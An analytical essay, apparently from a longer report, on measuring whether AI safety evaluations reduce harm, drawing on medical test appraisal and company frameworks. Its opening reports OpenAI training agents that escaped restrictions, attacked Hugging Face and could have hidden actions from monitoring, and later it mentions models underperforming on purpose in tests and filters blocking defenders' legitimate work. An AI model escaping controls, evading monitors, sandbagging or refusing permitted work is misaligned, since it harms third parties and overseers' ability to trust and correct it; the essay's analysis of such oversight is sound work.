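The incident of 20 September tested these changes. An agent in training got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. In July, the agents had been attacking Hugging Face for about eight days before an alert led OpenAI to them. But OpenAI took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the September run. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff missed the 30-minute target by a wide margin. Monitoring had improved more than the response to alerts, though one incident cannot show how either usually performs.

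OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, after teams of its own agents had tried to escape the new restrictions and found more flaws to fix. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also describes a review by METR and Redwood Research, published on 22 October, which found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

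### What evidence at Level 5 would look like

An evaluation works at Level 5 if fewer people come to harm because of it. All the evidence about Astra concerns the model's abilities, its behaviour in tests or OpenAI's decisions. To estimate the effect on harm, one could link these to the effect of restricting the model:

harm averted = c × (r₀ − r₁) × T

Here c is the probability that the evaluation changed the decision, r₀ is the harm the model would cause each month if everyone had full access, and r₁ is the monthly harm under the restrictions. T is the number of months until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Suppose that c is 50%, that full access would cause $40 million of damage a month, and that the restrictions reduce this to $10 million. If attackers have to wait six months, the evaluation averts $90 million of damage on average. If they have to wait only two months,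 it averts $30 million. The net benefit is this amount minus any harm done by the test itself and the costs of delays and false alarms.

T may be short, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. Restrictions could even make r₁ larger than r₀ if they hinder defenders more than attackers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites security researchers who say that limits on Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely available models with the safeguards removed. During the July attack, Hugging Face's staff used leading AI models to analyse the intrusion, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work.

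Nobody appears to have published a comparison of real harm under restricted and unrestricted access. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction comes closest, but it concerns attempted attacks in simulated tests and measures the benefit of safeguards. Part of that benefit can be credited to an evaluation only if the developer would have left the safeguards out without the evaluation.

Staggered releases could provide better evidence. In November OpenAI gave a new security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers first. A developer could choose at random which eligible organisations receive such a model early, and researchers could then compare how often the early and late groups had break-ins. If 5% of organisations without the model had a serious break-in during the waiting period and early access halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 organisations in each group for an 80% chance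 of detecting the difference.

Such a trial would measure how much access helps defenders but not how much it helps attackers, because someone who misuses the model can attack organisations in either group. A developer could study misuse by randomly assigning users to stricter or looser filters and counting confirmed cases of misuse in each group. Random assignment would be hard to defend for the most dangerous functions but reasonable for borderline requests, where OpenAI admits that its filters block legitimate work.

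The number of flaws that defenders fix is easier to measure. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. It also says a search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, covered 948 potential issues for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. But a repair prevents harm only if an attacker would have found and used the flaw, and users install the repair in time. Counting repairs therefore has the same weakness as counting changed treatments in medicine.

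### Can anyone measure harm that did not happen?

A sceptic could argue that averted harm can only be inferred. A year without attacks looks the same whether OpenAI's restrictions on Astra prevented one or there was never any danger. On this view, evidence at Level 5 cannot exist, and demanding it might encourage developers to wait for a disaster before acting.

Preventive medicine has the same problem with every individual patient. No doctor can identify the woman whose life a mammogram saved, but researchers can compare death rates between large groups. AI evaluation has lacked enough comparable cases to do this, but for some harms it now has them. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Researchers can count incidents this common and compare them across millions of tasks, though they cannot do the same for catastrophes.

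OpenAI has searched its records much more thoroughly since July, so the number of known incidents could rise even as the true rate falls. To compare incident rates fairly before and after a change in safeguards, researchers would have to apply the same monitor to records from both periods and check by hand how many cases it misses in each. METR has asked for some of the necessary access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and to remove parts of the training to test which ones produced the behaviour.

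Even good counts of small incidents may reveal little about catastrophes, which could have different causes. The sceptic is largely right about catastrophes, and developers will have to make decisions about them using linked evidence with at least one weak link. But a developer that claims its evaluations reduce everyday unauthorised behaviour could test that claim with data it already holds.

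## Radiology software before Britain's health assessors

An AI evaluation can prevent some harm and still not be worth its cost. Whether the benefit justifies the cost is a Level 6 question, and health services have standard methods for answering it whenever they decide whether to pay for a test. They now apply these methods to radiology software that uses AI. Researchers have also counted the evidence at each level for the software on this market.

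### How much evidence the products have

In their 2020 count, van Leeuwen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 products. They searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for the name of each product and vendor, added papers from the vendors, and sorted all the papers by the six levels. They then classified each product by the highest level that any of its papers addressed.

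A follow-up, also called *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), covered 173 products from 90 vendors and papers published up to March 2023. The table's last column comes from *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), a narrower count of software that finds and measures small lumps in the lungs.

| Highest level of evidence | 100 products (2020) | 173 products (2023) | 16 lung CT products (2025) |
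|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% | 38% |
| Level 1 or 2 | 18% | 35% | 13% |
| Level 3 or above | 18% | 31% | 50% |

Much of the improvement by 2023 came from products that had been on the market for some time. Among the 85 products that appeared in both of the larger counts, the share with no evidence fell from 61% to 19%. By subtraction, about half of the 88 newly listed products had no evidence, so someone buying a new product was only a little better informed than in 2020.

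The number of papers grew, but the kinds of study hardly changed. About 22% of the papers in the 2020 count addressed Level 3 or above, compared with 24% of the newer ones. The researchers also checked each paper's authors, funding and declared interests for links to the vendor, and found that 49% of the earlier papers and 45% of the newer ones were independent, a difference that chance could explain. Only 16% of the newer studies were prospective, meaning they were planned before the data were collected.

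A product can reach a high level in these counts without helping anyone, because a trial that found no benefit would still count as Level 5 evidence. Level 3 includes experiments in which radiologists read old images with and without the software, so their decisions did not affect any patient. On the other hand, vendors must give European regulators clinical evidence that the public cannot see, so a product without published papers may still have been tested. The 2023 count also ended before results from the MASAI breast screening trial came out.

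Of the 60 studies of lung software, one addressed Level 4 and none addressed Levels 5 or 6. Germany's 2024 rules nevertheless require computer-assisted detection for every CT scan in lung cancer screening. Large trials have shown that CT screening itself reduces deaths from lung cancer, but none of the 60 studies measured what the software adds to that benefit.

*Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* (Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues, 2024) proposes a seventh level, local efficacy, which is whether a product works in a particular hospital. The hospital would assess the software's effect on its budget and monitor its performance over time. This concern is sound, because even the simple sign of appendicitis worked in primary care and failed on surgical wards. But a hospital could ask any of the six questions about its own patients, so local efficacy is arguably a check to repeat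 at every level rather than a level above the others.

Evidence at Level 6 is especially scarce. *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?* (van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues, 2021) cites a systematic review that found only six eligible studies of AI's economic impact across health care. It also describes how American payers began reimbursing hospitals in 2002 for using computer-aided detection on mammograms, after which sales rose quickly. Studies in 2007 and 2015 found that the software did not improve detection in practice, and hospitals can no longer claim a separate payment for it.

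### Fracture software in urgent care

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on which technologies to use. One of its health technology assessments, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), covers five products that highlight possible fractures for staff in urgent care. A nurse or doctor there usually reads the X-ray first, and a specialist's definitive report can take days or weeks. Staff miss a fracture or diagnose it late in around 3% to 10% of cases.

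NICE asked whether staff do better with the software than without it, and whether the improvement could justify the cost. An outside assessment group found 16 relevant studies. The table lists the sensitivity NICE reports from one study of each product.

| Product | Who read the X-rays | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | Emergency physicians | 61% | 74% |
| RBfracture | Emergency care staff | 74% | 83% |
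| Rayvolve | Emergency care staff | 79% | 94% |
| TechCare Alert | Radiologists | 92% | 95% |
| qMSK | No study compared the two | – | – |

None of the main studies found that the software reduced staff's specificity. But most were retrospective and compared X-rays already known to show a fracture with others known to show none, which is Sackett and Haynes's Phase II design. None took place in British urgent care, and readers typically saw the X-ray but not the patient or the case notes. Some studies used the software's output as part of the reference standard, which would make the software look more accurate than it is. Clinical experts told NICE that unaided staff do better in practice than they did in these studies, which would leave less room for the software to help.

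### The cost of a year in good health

NICE measures health benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state that people value half as much counts as 0.5. The cost per QALY gained is the extra cost of a technology divided by the extra QALYs it brings. If a test costs £3,000 more than usual care and gains 0.2 QALYs, the cost is £15,000 per QALY.

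For the fracture software, the assessors used a limit of £20,000 per QALY and expressed the result as a net health benefit:

net health benefit = QALYs gained − extra cost / £20,000

The last term is the health the NHS could have gained by spending the money on something else. In an invented example, staff take 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 show a fracture. At £1 a scan, the software costs £1,000, equivalent to 0.05 QALYs. A missed fracture causes three weeks of pain that lower the patient's quality of life by 0.2, a loss of about 0.012 QALYs. If the software raises sensitivity from 74% to 83%, staff find 27 more fractures. This gains 0.31 QALYs, for a net benefit of 0.26.

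The benefit depends heavily on how accurate staff already are. If they would miss only 15 fractures without help and the software finds five of those, the net benefit falls to about 0.01. The benefit depends just as much on false alarms. If sensitivity rises to 83% as before but specificity falls from 87% to 75%, the 84 additional false alarms, at £100 each for a clinic visit, would turn the net benefit of 0.26 into a net loss of 0.16.

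The assessors built a similar but more detailed model with separate calculations for the wrist and hand, the ankle and foot, and the hip. BoneView, RBfracture and TechCare Alert had a positive net health benefit overall, but most of the confidence intervals included zero. Rayvolve's net health benefit was negative because the assessors relied on a study that found a specificity of 67% to 75%, compared with 87% for unaided staff. Its maker objected that the study had tested an outdated version. Another study found little change in specificity, so NICE's committee accepted that Rayvolve could be cost-effective too.

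The committee found that two of the assessors' mistaken assumptions make the software look worse than it is. The assessors had assumed that a missed fracture causes nothing worse than pain until the patient returns two to four weeks later, although the delay can make surgery necessary. They had also assumed that every false alarm about a hip leads to an unnecessary operation, when doctors would normally order another scan first. The doubtful accuracy figures, however, probably make the software look better than it is.

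The assessors then varied their assumptions. The results hardly changed when they altered the price by less than £3 a scan or added £50,000 for installation, but did change when they altered the accuracy figures. A study of accuracy in British urgent care could therefore change NICE's decision, but a more precise price estimate probably would not.

### Use while companies gather evidence

NICE allowed the NHS to use four of the five products for two years while their makers collect better evidence, and restricted the fifth, qMSK, to research. The makers of those four must confirm that they have agreements in place to collect the evidence and report to NICE every year, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if they fail to. After two years, NICE will decide whether the NHS can adopt the four products routinely. NICE has since renumbered the guidance without changing the recommendations.

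The evidence NICE wants includes how accurately staff detect fractures with and without the software (Level 3 in the product counts), changes in treatment and in referrals to fracture clinics (Level 4), and the costs and health effects of missed fractures (Levels 5 and 6). Two studies of BoneView were already under way, but both reused old images, so they could not show what happened to patients after diagnosis.

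NICE accepted this uncertainty because it judged the clinical risk to be low. Staff still make the treatment decisions, and a specialist later checks the X-rays and may catch a fracture that the software and the first reader both missed.

NICE was stricter in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023). The assessors found no relevant published evidence on patients referred by general practitioners, and even after widening their criteria, they found none for 10 of the 14 products. An error could mean a missed cancer or an unnecessary CT scan, so NICE restricted the software to research. Hospitals already using it could continue only if clinicians also reviewed the X-rays and the hospital formally evaluated the results.

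The government was already encouraging hospitals to adopt such software. According to NICE, it had announced a £21 million fund for AI diagnostics three months earlier, with chest X-rays as one of the priorities. The health department and research bodies planned to help the funded hospitals evaluate the software in use. These evaluations can provide the missing evidence only if hospitals collect comparable data on patients whose X-rays clinicians read without the software. A product also becomes harder to withdraw once a hospital has reorganised its staff around it.

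### What a test is worth before a decision

By varying their assumptions, the assessors showed which facts could change NICE's decision. Economists can quantify this as the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns something first.

In an invented example, a company must decide whether to release a product. There is a 90% probability that the product is sound, in which case releasing it brings a gain of 10. Otherwise it is harmful, and releasing it brings a loss of 60. Holding it back is worth 0. Releasing it without a test is worth, on average:

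0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

If the company knew for certain which kind of product it had, it would release the product only if it was sound, and the average would be 0.9 × 10 = 9. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 6 more than no test.

Now suppose that a test detects 80% of harmful products and correctly clears 90% of sound ones. If the company releases the product only after a negative result, the average is:

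0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 60 = 6.9

The test adds 3.9. If the company would release the product regardless of the result, the average stays at 3 and the test adds nothing, however accurate it is. If the company acts on only half of the positive results, chosen without regard to which are correct, the test adds half as much, 1.95.

A test can also be worthless to a company that is willing to act on it. In the table, the test stays the same and only the initial probability of harm changes.

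| Probability of harm | Value without the test | Value with the test | Test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.3 (release) | 9.3 (release anyway) | 0 |
| 10% | 3 (release) | 6.9 (release if negative) | 3.9 |
| 20% | 0 (hold back) | 4.8 (release if negative) | 4.8 |
| 50% | 0 (hold back) | 0 (hold back anyway) | 0 |

If the initial probability of harm is 1%, a positive result raises it to only 7.5%, and releasing the product is worthwhile as long as the probability is below one in seven. If it is initially 50%, a negative result lowers it to 18%, which is still too high. The test is therefore useful only if the initial probability is between about 2% and 43%. At 20%, the test helps by letting the company release a useful product it would otherwise have held back, so a safety test can be valuable even when it doesn't prevent a release.

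### Two hurdles for a test

To calculate what a test adds, assessors need to know its accuracy, which can be expensive to measure. Phelps and Mushlin (1988), in *Focusing Technology Assessment Using Medical Decision Theory*, proposed a cheaper first step. At Hurdle I, assessors assume the test is perfect and ask whether its information would be worth the cost. If not, they recommend against the test without running any new studies. If it passes, researchers measure its actual accuracy at Hurdle II and repeat the calculation. Phelps and Mushlin thought Hurdle II generally would not require a randomised trial.

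In the example, a test that costs 7 fails Hurdle I because even perfect knowledge is worth only 6. A test that costs 5 passes Hurdle I but, with the accuracy described, fails Hurdle II because it adds only 3.9. A test with the same accuracy that costs 2 passes both and leaves a net benefit of 1.9.

The National Academies' *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests* recommends Hurdle I for choosing which uses of a test to study. In 1984, experts thought MRI might be useful in up to 250 groups of diagnoses, far too many to study separately. But Hurdle I counts only a test's effect on decisions, so a test that reassures patients or replaces a dangerous procedure can fail it unless the assessors add those benefits separately.

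Hurdle I would suit AI evaluations because it doesn't require figures for sensitivity or specificity, and nobody has reliable ones for tests of hidden goals in ordinary models. A developer would still have to estimate the probability that its model is dangerous and the size of the possible harm, but it could reject some evaluations before spending years validating them.

Hurdle II is harder to apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current methods give unreliable assessments of what models can do and how they tend to behave, partly because models can deliberately underperform in tests. If the invented test had the 22.2% sensitivity that *AuditBench* found for its hardest models, it would add only 0.4 instead of 3.9. With the 51.3% found for the easiest models, it would add 2.2, and below 15% it would add nothing.

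### Has anyone appraised an AI evaluation this way?

Nobody appears to have published an official impact assessment or an academic model that weighs the cost of a frontier AI evaluation and the delay it causes against the harm it averts. The closest work, *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), studies an ordinary company's programme for evaluating the AI agents it uses, and argues that evaluation has value only through repairs that depend on its findings.

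The company received new findings every two weeks but changed the system its customers used only three times in five months. After one of those changes, in April, critical failures rose for six weeks before they fell. The paper suggests that the company had enough information but too little capacity for repairs, though it notes that the pattern would look the same if the company had been saving up changes for a few large updates. In either case, more frequent evaluation would have added little value.

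*Reliability of AI Agents* could not estimate the programme's value because the company evaluated every part of the system, leaving nothing for comparison. It instead examined how much the programme would have to be worth to cover its cost.

Developers of frontier models could ask the same question. In an invented example, an evaluation costs $2 million and delays a release by two weeks, at a cost to users of $10 million a week. The total is $22 million. If there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, and the evaluation detects 80% of dangerous models, it pays for itself if stopping a dangerous model averts at least $2.75 billion of harm:

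$22 million / (0.01 × 0.8) = $2.75 billion

False alarms would raise this figure. The delay accounts for nine-tenths of the cost, so the developer could save far more by testing during training than by finding cheaper testers. If the evaluation is done before the model is finished and causes no delay, the harm averted needs to be only $250 million.

Repairs also affect the result. In the release example, the company gave up every product that tested positive. If it could make each of them sound instead, the average value with the test would rise from 6.9 to 8.6, minus the cost of the repairs.

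### Harms that nobody can price

The main objection to such calculations is that people disagree about both the probability and the size of a catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who argues from cost-benefit analysis that there is "an overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks, because it would delay extraordinary benefits. Someone who thinks a catastrophe more likely could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that companies that must keep their estimated risk below a fixed limit may have an incentive to underestimate it.

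One reply is to stop comparing costs with benefits and look for the cheapest way to reach a chosen level of safety. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work critics of AI regulation have cited, accepts this for potential catastrophes. He thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe. For example, a government that has already decided to require protection against misuse could compare evaluations by their cost for each dangerous model they detect.

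Another reply is that people can disagree widely about the harm and still agree on the test. In the release example, the test is worth having for any loss between about 11 and 405. Below that range, the company should release the product even after a positive result, and above it, the company should hold the product back even after a negative one. Two people whose estimates of the loss differ by a factor of 36 could both want the company to run the test and act on it. A more sensitive test widens the range. One that detected 99% of harmful products would raise the upper limit to 8,100.

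This calculation does not help someone who regards the loss as practically infinite, as some people regard human extinction. For that person, no test that ever misses a harmful product could justify a release, so the calculation adds nothing to what they already believed. For such harms, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* sensibly recommends that risk estimates inform decisions but not settle them.

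Health services also face disputes about values. No experiment can determine how much a year of good health is worth, and NICE holds that the government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends on health. In 2026 the government raised the standard limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. The change so far applies only to technology appraisals, which mostly concern medicines, but NICE has proposed extending it to its other guidance.

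In Britain, politicians set the limit, outside assessors build the model, and companies can challenge the figures, as Rayvolve's maker did. A developer that appraises its own evaluation does all three jobs and also profits from the release. It could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing the calculation, so that people who disagree with its estimates of probability and harm can substitute their own.

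## What AI laws and safety frameworks ask for, and what decisions need

Some developers already have to evaluate their models, either by law or under safety frameworks they adopted voluntarily. In such a framework, a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous and plans stronger safeguards for models that have them. Anthropic published the first in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

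The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. The safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet this requirement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the law on 2 August 2026, with powers that include recalling a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar.

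The table compares these laws with three company frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Document | What developers assess | Must they show that tests are valid? (Level 2) | Does a result bind a decision? (Level 4) | Do they track outcomes? (Level 5) |
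|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Capabilities, tendencies and effects | Yes, with "high scientific and technical rigour" | Yes, they "will only proceed" if they find the risks acceptable | Monitoring and incident reports |
| California and New York | Catastrophic risks | No set standard | Only through the developer's own framework | Incident reports |
| Anthropic | Capabilities and behaviour, against four thresholds | No set standard, but a "strong argument" for safety in some cases | In some cases, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Risk reports every three to six months |
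| OpenAI | Capabilities in three "Tracked Categories" | Deeper studies can check quick tests | Yes, higher grades require stronger safeguards | Monitoring of models in use |
| Google DeepMind | Capabilities close to its "critical" levels | No set standard | Yes, it reviews the case for safety before release | Later reviews of that case |

None of these documents requires evidence that the evaluations reduce harm. Only Anthropic's framework explicitly requires the company to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. This is a Level 6 question, but the framework prescribes no method for answering it.

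Where results do bind decisions, the developer usually sets and applies the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that an internal advisory group at OpenAI judges whether safeguards are adequate, but management decides. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that for safeguards against misuse it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

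Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August. By November, the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public.

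### How good an evaluation must be under the EU code

The AI Act already required evaluations when Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) examined it, but there were no standards for the quality of those evaluations. They proposed four criteria, and the code now requires three of them: reproducibility, internal validity and external validity.

Reproducibility belongs to Level 1. An evaluation is reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same data and methods. It has internal validity if its results are as accurate as possible in the test setting. Developers can show this with large samples, blinded graders and precautions that keep the test questions out of the training data. External validity, which belongs to Level 2, means that a result can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment".

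The code is weakest on external validity. A developer may show it by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. But describing these differences does not measure the error they cause. The early BNP researchers could have described exactly how their healthy volunteers differed from patients without knowing how far specificity would fall among suspected cases. The code does not require an estimate of sensitivity or specificity, or a comparison with an independent reference standard.

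Its most specific requirements protect against false negatives. Developers must try to bring out a model's full abilities, at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They must also add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If developers recorded their predictions and later checked them to meet this requirement, they could produce the missing Level 2 data.

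Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough for most evaluations. The laboratory trial of novices took twice as long, so such evidence would have to come from earlier models or from a trial that starts during training. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers practices from fields such as psychology and biology for designing and documenting such uplift studies.

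Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe" to one already assessed. To count as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that materially raises the risk. A model that hid its abilities could meet the first condition, and the developer might not know enough to apply the second.

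The code also requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office how they decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators' findings influenced them. These accounts are evidence about Level 4, but developers write them after deciding, so they cannot replace a plan recorded before the results.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. This implied a pause if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic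 was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. Its main argument was that if careful developers stop and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also cited the limits of its tests. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. It had supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and newer models had already overtaken the ones to which they applied.

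Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before the policy change, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

Attaching a burdensome automatic consequence to an uncertain test can bias how people interpret the result. A radiologist who had to operate after every positive scan would have a reason to call borderline scans negative. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic responded by removing the consequence. It could have kept the consequence and let someone with no stake in the release interpret the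 results, as independent assessors do in some clinical trials.

The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the new AI research threshold, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and its own protections are worse. Neither commitment applies if a competitor already has such a model and hasn't contained the risk. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider it.

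The new threshold depends on an effect instead of a test score. Anthropic considers it crossed if AI plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, a year at double the pace is equivalent to multiplying it by 81. In July Anthropic clarified that the overall pace must rise. If progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI, and AI restores it to 9, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the threshold is not crossed. Such a threshold avoids having to translate a benchmark score into a real effect, but the company may not be able to confirm that it has been crossed until the acceleration has begun.

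Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it is better to admit constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow, and they value the new Risk Reports, which also cover some models that only employees use. Their remaining worry is that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

The new policy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether evaluations reach Level 4. Under the old policy, they could compare each decision with a rule written in advance, and they could see departures even when the rule had exceptions. Under the new one, they mostly have to rely on the explanation Anthropic publishes afterwards.

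### Incident reports as evidence about harm

Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Reports must describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events. California generally allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. Because the EU deadlines run from the day the developer finds out, a developer with poor monitoring can report long after the incident without breaking the rule.

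The code also covers accidents during testing, and such accidents can help developers check their safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. This resembles a Phase I study with a single patient. OpenAI built the system after the attack and knew what to look for, so the replay provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks or false alarms.

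Incident reports could also provide a reference standard for Level 2 on the harm reading, by showing whether models with worrying scores go on to cause more harm. But developers give those models stronger safeguards. Suppose a model with a worrying score would cause 100 incidents a month without safeguards and causes 10 with them, while a model with a lower score and few safeguards causes 20. The score correctly identified the more dangerous model, but it would look wrong if researchers judged it by incident counts alone. They therefore also need to know which safeguards each model had.

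For Level 5, they need rates instead of counts:

incident rate = reports / (share of incidents reported × amount of use)

Suppose AI agents perform one billion tasks in one year, and developers report half of the 40 incidents that occur, or 20. The next year, agents perform three billion tasks, and developers report three-quarters of the 60 incidents that occur, or 45. The true rate has halved from 40 to 20 incidents per billion tasks, although the number of reports has more than doubled.

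The EU code does not list how much a model was used among the contents of an incident report, and nobody knows what share of incidents developers detect. Regulators could ask for usage figures and have independent investigators search a random sample of records for missed incidents. Even then, a falling incident rate would not show that evaluations caused the fall. Showing that would require a comparison, such as a staggered release.

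### What device law leaves to those who pay

European law on medical tests also concentrates on the lower levels. Under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation of 2017, the maker of a laboratory test must show that what the test measures is associated with the condition, that the measurement is accurate and repeatable (analytical performance), and that the results correspond to patients' actual condition (clinical performance). These requirements cover Levels 1 and 2. According to the regulation's preamble, the benefit of a test lies in providing accurate medical information, while the patient's final outcome depends on what happens after the test. A maker can therefore generally sell a test without a trial that measures its effect on patients' health.

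Proof of benefit usually becomes necessary later, when the maker wants an insurer or health service to pay. This requirement can affect payment, as when American payers ended the separate payment for computer-aided detection on mammograms. The EU code resembles the earlier stage of this arrangement, but AI evaluation has no equivalent of the payers' requirement for proof of benefit.

A substitute for the payer would have to be independent of developers, care about outcomes and be able to withhold money. Companies that buy AI models can withhold money, but they care mainly about their own losses, and misuse often harms third parties. Governments are large customers with a duty to the public. They could buy only from developers that show their evaluations reduce incidents, although a government eager to have the most capable models may not insist on this.

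Liability insurers have a more direct interest wherever the law makes their customers pay for harm to others. In an invented example, 4% of insured companies that use AI agents each cause $2 million of damage in a given year, so the expected annual cost is $80,000 per insured company. If a testing programme reduced the share to 3%, it would save $20,000 per company, and the insurer could offer a discount of up to that amount. To have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, the insurer would need data on about 5,300 companies with the programme and 5,300 without it. A large insurer, or several that pooled their data, could collect this.

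Insurers cannot do this for catastrophes, which are too rare to give them data and could cost more than they can pay. A public assessor similar to NICE, not funded by developers, would be better suited to those risks. It would judge each evaluation as NICE judges a test, by asking whether acting on the result is worth the cost and delay.

Auditors can check a developer's claims, but they do not replace a payer. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy roughly once a year, and the review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's did at Anthropic for 11 weeks, could learn more. If they recorded what leaders believed and planned before each result, they would have evidence at Levels 3 and 4.

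### Is Level 2 evidence enough to restrict a model?

On the precautionary view, a developer or regulator should restrict a model once there is credible Level 2 evidence that it has a dangerous capability. Samwald and colleagues endorse the precautionary principle for risks that no one can fully assess from the available data. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened safeguards when they could not rule out such a capability. Supporters can argue that Level 5 evidence may not exist until people have been hurt.

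The opposing view is that a restriction is an intervention like any other, so whoever imposes it should show that it helps. In medicine, a positive scan does not prove that surgery works. Restrictions also harm some people, such as a security team that cannot use the best model to repair its software.

The two sides partly disagree about which intervention is new. A drug regulator puts the burden of proof on the maker of the new product, which here would be the model. Opponents of precaution put it on whoever proposes the restriction. A comparison of costs avoids having to choose, because restricting the model is worthwhile if:

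p × H × e > C

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the harm a dangerous model would cause without the restriction, e is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent, and C is the restriction's cost. In an invented example, C is $40 million and the developer estimates p at 2% before testing. H is $500 million if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can withdraw the model when problems appear, and $10 billion if it publishes the weights, which it cannot withdraw.

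| Situation | Restrict if p is above | Result needed to change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can withdraw the model, e = 80% | 10% | Positive, with a likelihood ratio above 5.4 |
| Developer can withdraw the model, e = 10% | 80% | Positive, with a likelihood ratio above 196 |
| Developer publishes the weights, e = 80% | 0.5% | Negative, with a likelihood ratio below 0.25 |

A developer that can withdraw a model needs evidence before restricting it, but one that cannot withdraw it needs evidence before releasing it. Even with no false alarms, a test would need a sensitivity of about 75% to give the required negative result, well above what *AuditBench* found for its easiest models.

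The opponents are right that e matters. Level 2 evidence about the model affects only p, and no test result can justify a restriction that prevents no harm. But they ask for too much if they require a trial first, because a developer can estimate e from how hard the safeguards are to evade and whether attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Level 2 evidence is therefore enough for a restriction that plausibly works and has few downsides, while one with serious downsides needs better evidence of its benefit.

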